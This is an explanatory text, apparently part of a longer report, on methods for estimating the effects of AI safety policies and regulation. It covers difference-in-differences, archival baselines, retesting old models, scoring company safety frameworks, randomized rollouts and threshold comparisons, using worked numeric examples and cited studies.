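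Both rules depend on the ends of the range, which may be the least believable values in it. Dominitz and Manski therefore propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs in the range. These weights are not probabilities and need not sum to 1. If the regulator considered only effects of 5 and 20, with weights of 1 and 0.2, the weighted mistakes would be 1 × 3 = 3 and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which would reverse the decision. Evidence on whether a 20-point effect is realistic would then help the regulator more than a more precise measurement of the 20-point gap.

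## Rebuilding a baseline from archives and old models

The bounds for Early firms are wide because nobody scored those firms before they adopted the policy. But an outcome that nobody measured then may have left traces that an evaluator can measure now. In 2023, few people tracked how many days after their US launch new AI models reached Europe. The launch announcements are still online, so anyone can count the days today. An outcome is lost only if no record survives from which to reconstruct it. For example, we probably can't find out how often a company's managers overruled their safety testers in 2022 unless someone kept the emails.

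Suppose the invented example had a wave 0, when no firm was under the policy and nobody was keeping scores. Early firms would have scored 54 and Never firms 44. If an evaluator could recover those two numbers, the usual formula would give the effect on Early firms in wave 1:

(70 − 54) − (50 − 44) = 10

### Release dates of 375 language models

Companies announce when and where a new model becomes available because they want customers to use it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It identifies the models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never arrived, and gives the most likely reason for each, based on public sources.

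In the EU, 11% of releases (about 41) were late or missing, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK. The researchers count 68 cases in all, so they apparently count a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attribute 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

These percentages depend on what counts as a release. Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but European developers could build software on it from the same day as American ones. A simple percentage also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, so GovAI looked separately at whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, but Claude 3 Opus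 was top-ranked during part of the EU's wait for the web version.

The overall rate of delays can also change because the mix of companies changes. Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU about 26% of the time, more than any other company's. Suppose the rate for the other companies was 6%. If Meta's share of all releases fell from half to a tenth, the overall rate would fall from 16% to 8% without any company changing its behavior. GovAI found that delays became less common over time, and suggests this was because companies became more commercial and regulators clarified the rules. An evaluator could check whether the mix of companies also contributed by calculating the trend within each company.

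### Stated reasons and comparisons of trends

The researchers consider data protection law the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, one month before the first release in the dataset, so the dataset contains no releases from before the law. Earlier records would hardly help, because companies released few models of this kind before 2018. The UK isn't an untreated comparison either, because it kept broadly similar rules after leaving the EU. The 4-point gap between the EU and the UK could at most reflect differences in how regulators apply those rules. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification in the EU.

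The researchers had no usable comparison for the GDPR, so they had to rely on the reasons given in public sources. Unlike a comparison of trends, a company's explanation may identify which of two laws caused the trouble when both affect the same companies in the same years.

The disadvantage is that a company's explanation may not reveal what would have happened without the law. Suppose a company launches a model in Europe 60 days late and blames a data protection review, but translating the product would have taken 45 days anyway. The law then caused only 15 days of the delay. Companies that want looser rules also have a reason to blame regulation. GovAI acknowledges that the primary cause need not be the only one, but summaries can omit this caveat. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes one of the researchers as saying that European regulation,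 primarily the GDPR, "led" companies to delay releases or withhold them.

For the AI Act, an evaluator could compare trends, because the Act covers releases in the EU but not in the UK. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so an exact calculation would divide the releases at that date. The published figures allow a rougher one:

| Period | Late or missing in the EU | Late or missing in the UK | Gap |
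|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to May 2026 | 11% | 7% | 4 points |
| January to May 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The gap closed, so difference-in-differences would suggest that the Act reduced late releases in the EU by about 4 percentage points. This estimate is hard to believe. If European regulators were slower to clarify data protection law, the EU had more catching up to do, and the gap would probably have narrowed without the Act. The rates also can't fall below zero, so the UK's rate had less room to fall.

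The comparison could also miss a delay the Act caused. A company that prefers to launch across Europe on the same day might delay its UK release too, and subtracting the UK delay would then remove the effect. If the company also postponed the American launch, the dataset would show no delay at all. The dataset also counts only public releases, while several advanced models in early 2026, including Claude Mythos, went only to selected organizations.

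*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the data include only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI, which regulators couldn't enforce until August 2026. The finding is some evidence that the Act caused no large disruption in its first months, and little evidence of what companies will do when they can be fined.

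### Medical devices, patents and share prices

Regulators keep lists of approved medical devices, and patent offices keep dated applications. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) used such records to compare the periods before and after the AI Act's announcement. They examined approvals of AI-enabled devices, patent filings, and venture capital for AI healthcare companies in the EU over six years. Their sources included the US Food and Drug Administration, a register of health AI products, and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

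Researchers found a sustained, statistically significant change only in data from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. That difference is weak evidence about the Act because the two groups could also have differed before the announcement.

A large change may not be statistically significant. Suppose regulators approved 20 devices in an average quarter, with a standard deviation of 6, and a study covered 12 quarters before the announcement and 12 after. If the quarters were independent, the 95% margin of error for the change would be about 1.96 × 6 × √(2/12), or 4.8 devices. An observed fall of 20%, or four devices a quarter, would therefore not be significant.

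Graham and Nur Akcan also couldn't measure how the Act's duties affect medical devices, because the EU, according to LexBlog, postponed the deadline for those products to August 2028. They could observe only how companies and investors responded to the prospect of regulation.

Another EU law makes even that response hard to isolate. The Medical Device Regulation has imposed many new requirements on the same products since May 2021. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes a shortage of regulatory capacity that kept products off the market, and anecdotal evidence that companies had started seeking American approval first. If 10 devices moved from the EU to the United States for this reason, EU approvals would fall by 10 and American approvals would rise by 10. Comparing the two changes would wrongly attribute a loss of 20 approvals to the AI Act.

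Researchers have used venture capital records to detect effects of other regulation. Funcas (2026), a Spanish think tank, reports that American investors made 13% fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect, but that the decline eventually eased. A study covering only the first months would have overstated the lasting effect, while an average over many years might have hidden the initial fall.

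Share prices provide a much finer baseline because exchanges record them every trading day. In an event study, the analyst estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, then subtracts that movement from the actual return around an announcement. If a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises 2% on an announcement day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 0.8%. This is an estimate of how investors changed their view of the company's future profits.

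*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, applies this method to the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs had higher returns around the announcement. The pattern was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with prior compliance experience. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. The paper interprets this to mean that investors valued experience with European regulation because they expected it to help companies adapt to the new rules.

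The result concerns differences between companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abnormal returns averaged 0.8% for companies with both characteristics, 0.2% for those with only a large EU presence, 0.1% for those with only rapid AI hiring, and zero for the rest. The extra return associated with the combination would be (0.8 − 0.2) − (0.1 − 0) = 0.5 percentage points. If the proposal had lowered every company's value by a further 1%, this difference would still be 0.5 points. Investors may also have favored experienced companies because they expected the rules to hurt rivals more, which would help those companies' profits whether or not the rules made AI safer.

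Event studies miss any effect that investors had anticipated before the announcement. This one is also of limited use for evaluating rules on frontier models, because the 2021 proposal did not yet include the duties for general-purpose models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded.

All these records capture costs and availability better than safety. Companies publicize their launches and investors track their deals, but nobody records the accidents that safeguards prevent. Research on other regulation has the same imbalance. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* identifies eight ways in which that law hinders medical software, including delays, higher expenses and limits on software updates, and leaves its effect on patient safety to future research. A legislator who read only studies of this kind would learn about a law's burdens but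 not its benefits.

### Testing old models again

Old models are a more direct source of evidence on safety. A model doesn't change if nobody alters its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so testers can give a 2023 model a test written in 2026. Giving old and new models the same test also avoids the changes in measurement that made the Transparency Index's editions hard to compare.

The evaluator first lists every model that each company offered just before the policy and at some date after it, including models that are no longer available. For each, the evaluator needs the exact version that people used, since companies often update a model without changing its name. The evaluator then recreates each model's original setting as closely as possible, including any standing instructions from the company and any filters. Testers give every model the same questions, and preferably one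 grader scores all the answers without knowing which model produced them. Finally, the evaluator averages each company's models, perhaps weighted by how many people used them, and applies the difference-in-differences formula.

In the invented example, testing the wave 0 models would ideally produce the missing scores of 54 and 44. Several things could go wrong:

| Problem | Early firms' scores, wave 0 and wave 1 | Never firms' scores, wave 0 and wave 1 | Estimated effect |
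|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54, 70 | 44, 50 | 10 |
| Early's least safe old models no longer run | 58, 70 | 44, 50 | 6 |
| Early's old filters no longer exist | 49, 70 | 44, 50 | 15 |
| Early's new models learned the test questions in training | 54, 74 | 44, 50 | 14 |
| Modern attacks lower old scores, especially Early's | 46, 70 | 40, 50 | 14 |

Each error would cancel if it changed both groups' scores by the same number of points. That is more plausible when the two groups' models are similar in age and design.

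Retired models are hard to test mainly when the developer kept the weights private. Anyone with a copy of a downloadable model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. Outsiders can test a retired private model only if the developer still has the weights and agrees to provide access. The models that researchers can't test may be unusual, because a company has good reason to withdraw a model that behaved badly.

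An evaluator can bound what the missing models would have scored. Suppose a quarter of Early's wave 0 models are missing and the rest average 58. If the missing ones would have averaged between 20 and 60, the full average is between 48.5 and 58.5, and the effect is between 5.5 and 15.5 points. Incident reports or old reviews of the missing models could narrow the range.

The old safeguards are harder to recover than the weights. Chatbot users interact with a whole system, which may block dangerous requests, filter answers and suspend accounts. These safeguards often run on separate software that the company replaces without announcing it. An evaluator could remove the safeguards from the new models too and compare only the underlying models. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out whatever the policy achieved through the safeguards. If 3 points of a policy's 10-point effect came from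 better filters, the estimate would be 7 points.

Companies train new models on internet text, which may include published safety tests and discussions of the right answers. A new model could then do well on a test without being any safer in use. Older models wouldn't have this advantage because they finished training before the test existed. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can write new questions and keep them private, but the questions shouldn't depend on events that happened after the older models were trained.

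Testers have also become better at elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. A model that failed a hacking test in 2023 might pass it with today's software for controlling AI agents. A model that refused every harmful request its testers could think of might comply when someone uses a technique discovered two years later. Testing an old model with current methods measures how dangerous it would be if it were released now. To estimate how much harm the policy prevented in its first year, the evaluator would need to use the methods people were using that year. Testing with both sets of methods would show how much the estimate depends on this choice.

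Results from when a model was new could help correct these errors. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British government's testing institute has evaluated over 30 models since November 2023 and published the results in aggregate. If the institute repeated one of its early tests on the same model, the difference between the two results would show how much the loss of old safeguards, or other changes in the testing conditions, affected the outcome. Its individual results might also serve as a baseline for companies that adopted safety policies after 2023. But they start two months too late for the first company policies, and the published aggregate figures can't support a comparison between companies.

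Evaluators can put many generations of models on one scale, at least for capability. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The margins of error are still wide. The 90% interval for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from that month, runs from 133 to 138, which equals about four months of progress at the frontier. A safety scale with similar precision could detect a large effect but might miss a modest one. Evaluators could also use the capability scores to check whether a safety test mostly measures capability, the problem that Casper and colleagues raise.

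### Scoring archived policies with one rubric

Companies' safety policies are public, dated documents, and many old versions survive in web archives. An evaluator can score them all with one rubric at any later date. The evaluator could follow the example of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the policies of twelve companies.

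Their rubric has 65 weighted criteria in four equally important areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the best possible treatment. A company gets less credit for writing that it "may consider" a measure than for promising to take it. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best existing treatment of every criterion would score 54%.

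Two companies revised their policies during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it may give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one of its danger thresholds partly by whether AI doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In the next version of its policy, it refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates." Both companies lost points on the relevant criteria.

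An evaluator could extend this to every archived version, but would have to rescore the old documents instead of reusing their original scores. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, while the later one covered only its safety policy. A difference between the two sets of scores could come entirely from that change.

Scorers should ideally not know which company wrote a document or what the company did afterward, though the policies' recognizable names and vocabulary make this difficult. Independent scoring would also help. In the SaferAI study, one researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the scores, so their eventual agreement doesn't show how often they would have agreed without seeing the first score. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this, but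 an evaluator could avoid the conflict by using other scorers for that company.

A modern rubric may also be unfair to older documents, because a 2023 policy might describe a sensible practice in words that a 2026 scorer doesn't recognize as meeting the criterion. Researchers can check for this by applying an older rubric as well. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) came out when only four companies had published such policies, so its seven criteria can't have been fitted to the later ones. If both rubrics show the same change, the choice of criteria probably doesn't explain it.

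These scores can't be used to tell whether adopting a policy made a company safer, since a company with no policy would score zero and any policy would raise its score. They are more useful for studying how later laws affect what companies promise. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published policy, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer. The EU's Code of Practice encourages more specific promises, because it requires policies that meet specified criteria.

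The xAI revision appeared in August 2025, the same month that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, but this timing doesn't establish that European regulation weakened xAI's promises. The evaluator would also need to score companies that the duties or the Code didn't affect, to see whether their promises weakened too. A company may also move its commitments to another document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and an evaluator who scored only its older policy could mistake such a move for a weakening.

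A more basic limitation is that a policy's text is not the company's conduct. Let T be the score for the text, C the score that the company's actual conduct deserves, and R the difference, T − C. Then

DiD in T = DiD in C + DiD in R

Suppose a law leads covered companies to improve their conduct by 3 points and to document 5 points' worth of existing practices. If other companies change nothing, the text-based estimate of the law's effect is 8 points, but its effect on conduct is 3.

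Stelling and colleagues give examples of how a policy's text can overstate or understate what a company does. xAI committed in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. In 2022, Anthropic described a method of searching for unknown risks, but the scorers couldn't credit it unless it appeared in the policy. Scoring text alone can also change how companies rank. Meta's policy scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a broader range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

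Evaluators can measure conduct more directly by choosing promises that leave public evidence. If a company promised to publish test results with every major model, evaluators can record whether each model's results appeared on time. They can use archived launch pages to extend that record to the years before the promise. This would provide a baseline for one kind of conduct, although a company could publish its results on time and still test badly.

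### Asking companies what they remember

When no document or model survives, an evaluator can ask people what their company used to do, but the policy may change how they remember it. Suppose managers at Early firms are proud of their new safety program and remember the old one as scoring 50 points when it scored 54. The estimate becomes (70 − 50) − (50 − 44) = 14 instead of 10. Managers who believe their company was always careful might instead remember 60, which gives an estimate of 4. The errors cancel only if adopters and non-adopters misremember by the same amount, and adopters have had a particular reason to revise their view.

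The answers also depend on who gives them. Some of the people who ran safety testing in 2023 have changed employers, and those who left over a disagreement may remember things that current staff would not report.

Surveys can also seem to contradict records when the two measure different things. An opinion article published by FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays and a third said they had removed features to comply with rules. The 60% figure is far above the 11% and 7% in GovAI's data, but the survey counts developers with delays, while GovAI counts late releases. If a developer makes eight releases and each has an independent 11% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.89⁸, or 61%. The survey also covers many firms besides the four whose releases GovAI examined.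 Both results could therefore be right even if every respondent remembered perfectly, though respondents who dislike regulation may also be more likely to recall a delay or blame the rules for it.

Specific questions will probably get better answers than general ones. Asking how many people worked full-time on safety testing in June 2023 leaves less room for reinterpretation than asking whether the company took safety seriously, and someone can check the answer against payroll records. The evaluator should also ask companies that never adopted the policy the same questions.

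A few questions with known answers would also help, such as when a particular model became available in Europe. If adopters answer those questions less accurately than other companies do, their memories of unrecorded outcomes deserve less trust.

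## Random or arbitrary order of adoption

Evaluators need a baseline because the firms that adopt a policy first usually differ from the rest. If the order is random, early and late adopters differ only by chance, and comparing them after the policy begins gives an unbiased estimate of its effect.

If a regulator had drawn lots to decide when each firm in the invented example came under the policy, the safest firms would have been as likely to come last as first. On average over all possible draws, every group would have scored 50 in wave 1 without the policy. The firms drawn first would have scored 60 with it, and their 10-point lead over the others would have been the policy's true effect.

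In the earlier notation, a lottery makes E[Y(0) | D = 1] equal to E[Y(0) | D = 0] on average, so the selection gap is zero. It also makes adopters' and non-adopters' outcomes with the policy equal on average, so comparing the two groups estimates the policy's average effect on all firms in the lottery, not only on adopters.

### What a baseline adds when timing is random

A single draw can still be unlucky, and a baseline helps to correct for that. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, study estimators that subtract some multiple of the earlier gap between the groups from the later one:

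estimate = (later gap) − β × (earlier gap)

With β = 0, this is the comparison without a baseline. With β = 1, it is difference-in-differences. The adjustment for firms that adopt after an incident had the same form, and there the wrong multiple gave a biased answer. Under random timing, any β chosen in advance is unbiased. The later gap equals the policy's effect on average, and the earlier gap is zero on average as long as nobody has reacted to the policy yet, so

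E[estimate] = effect − β × 0 = effect

A lottery among four firms shows this. Without the policy, they would score 60, 50, 50 and 40 in wave 1, and each scored 6 points less in wave 0. The regulator draws two of them to adopt in wave 1, and the policy adds 10 points. There are six equally likely draws:

| Wave 1 scores the chosen firms would have had without the policy | Gap in wave 0 | Estimate, β = 0 | Estimate, β = 0.5 | Estimate, β = 1 |
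|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 (two draws) | +10 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 60 and 40, or 50 and 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 and 40 (two draws) | −10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average over all six draws | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three estimators are right on average, but the one without a baseline is off by 10 points in four of the six draws. The baseline improves precision but isn't needed for validity.

Difference-in-differences is perfect here only because the gaps between firms never change. Suppose instead that scores vary equally in both periods, that the correlation between a firm's earlier and later score is ρ, and that the policy affects every firm equally. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to

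1 − 2βρ + β²

The relative variance is 1 when β = 0, which ignores the baseline, and 2 − 2ρ when β = 1, which is difference-in-differences. Difference-in-differences is therefore less precise than ignoring the baseline whenever ρ is below 0.5. The variance is smallest when β = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0.99, ignoring the baseline makes the standard error about seven times larger than using β = ρ, as Roth and Sant'Anna also found in simulations.

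Estimating the best β from the data works well with many units. With only a dozen AI companies, fixing β beforehand would be safer, because an analyst who tries several values could pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

The method requires the timing to be truly random, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends. In the original example, Early firms would have led Never firms by 10 points in wave 0. With β = 0.7, the method would therefore estimate an effect of 20 − 0.7 × 10 = 13 points in wave 1, while difference-in-differences would give the correct estimate of 10.

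### Police training in Chicago

The Chicago Police Department randomly assigned officers dates for procedural justice training, which taught them to treat people respectfully and neutrally and to explain their decisions. Roth and Sant'Anna analyzed 72 months of records on 5,537 officers. The first group trained in month 17 and the last in month 72.

An earlier study had found that the training greatly reduced complaints and the use of force, but it had not allowed for the different sizes of the groups trained each month. The original team corrected the error with Roth and Sant'Anna, using the cohort-and-period estimator described earlier. The corrected estimates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Choosing β from the data made their confidence intervals considerably narrower. The table gives effects as percentages of the average before the program, with 95% confidence intervals.

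| Outcome | Cohort-and-period estimator (β = 1) | β estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33 to +1) | −5% (−13 to +4) |
| Sustained complaints | +2% (−75 to +79) | −15% (−33 to +2) |
| Use of force | −25% (−46 to −4) | −18% (−32 to −3) |

The interval for complaints is half as wide as with the older method, which would need about four times as many officers to match it. The new interval excludes reductions of more than 13%, whereas the older one included a reduction of 33%.

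Some officers may not have followed the lottery, since they could apparently volunteer to train before their assigned date, and the data include only the dates they trained. Roth and Sant'Anna found no significant differences in earlier outcomes between officers trained at different times. They did find a significant difference in earlier use of force when they added officers from the pilot program and special units, who were known not to have followed the lottery, so the check can detect at least some violations. After they excluded officers trained in the final year, when volunteering was probably most common, the estimated effect on force shrank and was no longer significant. The evidence that training reduced force is therefore fairly weak.

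An AI company or regulator could avoid this problem by recording each unit's assigned date as well as its actual one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns experiments that give some people access to AI, recommends comparing participants by assigned group in the main analysis, whether or not they complied. This comparison estimates the effect of being assigned an early date, which is smaller than the effect of the measure if many units ignore their dates.

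### Stepped-wedge trials

In what medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually receives the measure, and a lottery decides the order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, found only 12 completed or planned studies, but the design has since become common. A 2026 review, *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa*, covers 85 reports from that region alone.

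Here is a schedule for three groups of firms drawn by lot, with the average scores to expect if the policy works as in the invented example:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | **Policy: 60** | **Policy: 70** | **Policy: 80** |
| Drawn second | No policy: 50 | **Policy: 66** | **Policy: 76** |
| Drawn third | No policy: 50 | No policy: 56 | **Policy: 72** |

Trials normally begin with a period in which no unit has the measure, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*. This schedule has no such period, but the evaluator can still estimate effects by comparing groups within a wave. The policy adds 60 − 50 = 10 points in wave 1. In wave 2, it adds 70 − 56 = 14 points for the group drawn first and 66 − 56 = 10 points for the group drawn second.

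In wave 3 every firm is under the policy, so the 8-point gap (80 − 72) between the first and third groups is only the effect of adopting two waves sooner.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes these "vertical" comparisons from "horizontal" ones, which compare a group with its own past. The second group's rise from 50 to 66 comes from a horizontal comparison, and 6 of the 16 points would have happened anyway. Most analyses combine both kinds and adjust for time, but only the vertical comparisons rely on the lottery alone. That adjustment can be difficult when conditions change quickly. During the Ebola epidemic, critics of a proposed stepped-wedge vaccine trial worried that infection rates and people's precautions were changing too fast to adjust for. AI models probably change fast enough to raise the same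 worry.

### Inspections and audits in random order

A regulator with few inspectors has to visit some AI developers before others, and could choose the order by lottery. No well-known study has randomized when AI companies came under a safety rule or were inspected. Illinois could have created such an order by giving developers different start months for its annual audits, but the audit requirement begins for all of them on the same day.

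A lottery for inspection dates would estimate the effect of having been inspected, not the effect of living under an inspection regime. If the prospect of a visit raised every developer's score by 4 points and the visit itself added 6, comparing inspected developers with those still waiting would show only the 6-point difference. Developers who know their dates may also prepare just before them, which would shrink the difference further. The emergency medicine primer advises keeping units unaware of their start dates where possible, though it acknowledges that units may want time to prepare.

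The small number of developers is a more serious difficulty. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing five inspected developers with five others gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × 15 × √(2/5), or 19 points. The evaluator would usually miss a 10-point effect. A baseline with a correlation of 0.9 to the later scores would reduce the margin to about 8 points. A lottery can prevent bias without a baseline, but a study of frontier developers may still be of little use without one.

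### Rollouts within one developer

A developer can instead randomize across millions of user accounts, as technology companies routinely do when they test new features. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), the social media platform RedNote tested a new model for its AI search by converting each user ID into a number and using that number to sort users into groups, each with 10% of the traffic. This kept each user in the same group throughout. The same procedure would also work for testing a safeguard.

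*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized test of a safeguard in Google's Gemini chatbot. The safeguard is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the chatbot's choice of words that lets a detector recognize the text later. Google sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it. Across about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were positive differed by 0.01% and the share that were negative by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Google then adopted the watermark.

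The experiment measured whether watermarking lowered the quality of the chatbot's text, but not whether it reduced deception, which would require following the text after it left the chatbot. No similarly prominent published experiment has randomized a safeguard and measured misuse, although companies may well run such tests privately.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 accounts break a rule against writing malicious software, and a company gives a new filter to one million accounts and withholds it from another million. The margin of error for the difference in violation rates between the groups would be about 0.9 accounts per 10,000, so the company could detect a fall from 10 to 9 per 10,000 without any baseline. It would have to detect violations in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, if the filter also logged attempts, the company would record more violations in the group that had it.

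Comparing accounts can't measure the full effect of a company-wide safety policy. Such a policy may change how the company trains its models, who can stop a release, or whether it releases a model at all, and these changes reach every account at once.

Users can also move between groups. Suppose a company applies the filter to half its accounts, and each half would have 100 successful misuse attempts without it. The filter stops 40 attempts in its half, but 20 of those users try again from unfiltered accounts and succeed. The company then records 60 successful attempts with the filter and 120 without it. The difference between the halves is 60, but the filter reduced the total by only 20, from 200 to 180.

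Randomizing whole regions or products could keep such users within one group. The AI evaluation guidelines recommend choosing units large enough to contain any spillover. This makes estimates less precise, because ten regions provide only ten independent assignments, however many accounts they contain.

### Dates that only look random

Researchers often argue that a policy's timing was as good as random even though nobody randomized it. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American social security office closures, in which some characteristics of an office predicted whether it would close but none consistently predicted when. Comparing the offices that eventually closed with each other was therefore more convincing than comparing them with offices that stayed open.

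Legislative calendars could also make the order of adoption arbitrary. A state whose legislature meets every other year may pass an AI law a year later than a state with annual sessions, for reasons unrelated to AI. If both laws covered local employers' use of hiring software, an evaluator could compare employers in the two states during that year. With only two states, though, anything else that differed between them could explain the result. The comparison would not work for frontier developers, which offer the same models in both states.

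Court delays are less promising. A judge may suspend a rule only for the companies that sued, but those companies chose to sue, perhaps because complying would have cost them the most. If the judge suspends the rule for everyone, there is no comparison group.

The EU postponed its high-risk duties to new dates that differ only by type of product. Even if politics made these dates somewhat arbitrary, that is useful only if they differ between otherwise similar firms. Comparing providers of stand-alone systems with makers of regulated products therefore still requires parallel trends.

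If a policy is delayed for all firms, no firms with the policy can be compared with firms without it at the same time, so its effect can't be separated from whatever else changed when it started. In the earlier notation, a firm's score is α + φₜ + τDₜ, where τ is the policy's effect. If every firm has the same status Dₜ, we can estimate only the sum of the common shift φₜ and τDₜ. An average that rises from 50 to 66 when the delayed policy starts could reflect a shift of 6 and an effect of 10, or a shift of 16 and no effect.

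Evaluators can partly test a claim of random timing. Roth and Sant'Anna suggest checking whether groups with different dates had different earlier outcomes, whether a made-up earlier start date produces an "effect," and whether fixed characteristics predict the dates. Only the last check is possible for firms without a baseline, and it could use characteristics such as a firm's age or headquarters location. Roth and Sant'Anna also warn that such tests can miss real violations. With ten developers, a test would detect only very large differences, so knowing how officials set the dates is better evidence.

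### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery leaves some people without a safeguard for longer than others. In 13 of 31 articles on stepped-wedge trials, researchers justified the design by arguing that everyone gets the intervention in the end. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* rejects this argument because, if it is wrong to deprive people of an effective measure, the promise of later access doesn't explain why a delay is acceptable.

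Hargreaves and colleagues give a better reply, which is that randomizing the order doesn't add to the total delay if a measure has to be phased in anyway. A regulator that can inspect only five developers at a time loses little by drawing lots for the first five. If it could inspect all of them at once, delaying some inspections would be justified only if it were really uncertain whether inspections help.

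Even an unavoidable delay can be dangerous if the lottery leaves the riskiest developer until last. The regulator could inspect the most dangerous developers immediately and randomize the order for the rest. The lottery would then provide no evidence about the developers that matter most, but that is probably the right choice when the possible harm is catastrophic. For the same reason, a company with a working filter against biological weapons shouldn't leave it off for a random half of its users. A filter that might block many legitimate questions is a better candidate for a randomized rollout.

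Companies may also object that it is unfair to bear the cost of a rule before their competitors do. Any staged rollout has this drawback, but a lottery at least prevents officials from favoring particular firms. Short stages would limit the disadvantage.

A regulator can randomize the order of adoption only if the law allows it. A statute that sets one date for every company rules this out, while a general power to inspect may allow the agency to choose the order of inspections. Legislators could write a randomized schedule into the statute before its duties begin.

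## Comparing firms and models just above and below a legal threshold

Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size. A frontier developer with $501 million in revenue has to publish a safety framework under California's SB 53, while a nearly identical one with $499 million does not. If firms just above the threshold are much safer than firms just below it, the law is the most likely explanation. A regression discontinuity design uses this reasoning to estimate a policy's effect using only data collected after the policy began.

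### The jump at the cutoff

Let X be a firm's size and c the cutoff. The analyst compares the average outcome as size approaches the cutoff from above with the average as it approaches from below:

jump = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Firms above the cutoff show their outcomes with the policy, Y(1), and firms below it show their outcomes without it, Y(0). The design assumes continuity, meaning that E[Y(1) | X = x] and E[Y(0) | X = x] change smoothly with size at c. Both limits then equal the averages at the cutoff itself, so

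jump = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

Suppose a policy covers firms with more than $500 million in revenue and adds 10 points to their safety scores. Without it, a firm would score 40 points plus 2 for every $100 million in revenue. Firms just below the cutoff score 50 and firms just above it score 60, so the 10-point jump equals the policy's true effect. The comparison is valid even if large firms differ from small ones in other ways, as long as none of those differences begins abruptly at $500 million.

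The result applies to firms near the cutoff, so the estimate would still be 10 points even if the policy added 25 points at a company with $50 billion in revenue.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Few firms are exactly at the cutoff, so the analyst must choose a bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which firms are included in the comparison. Suppose there are 40 firms for every $100 million of revenue, evenly spread, and the scores of firms with the same revenue have a standard deviation of 15 points. The analyst could subtract the average score below the cutoff from the average above it, or fit a line to the scores on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

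| Bandwidth | Firms on each side | Difference in averages | Gap between fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 80 | 14 ± 4.6 | 10 ± 9.3 |
| $50 million | 20 | 11 ± 9.3 | 10 ± 18.6 |

(The figures are the expected estimates with their 95% margins of error.)

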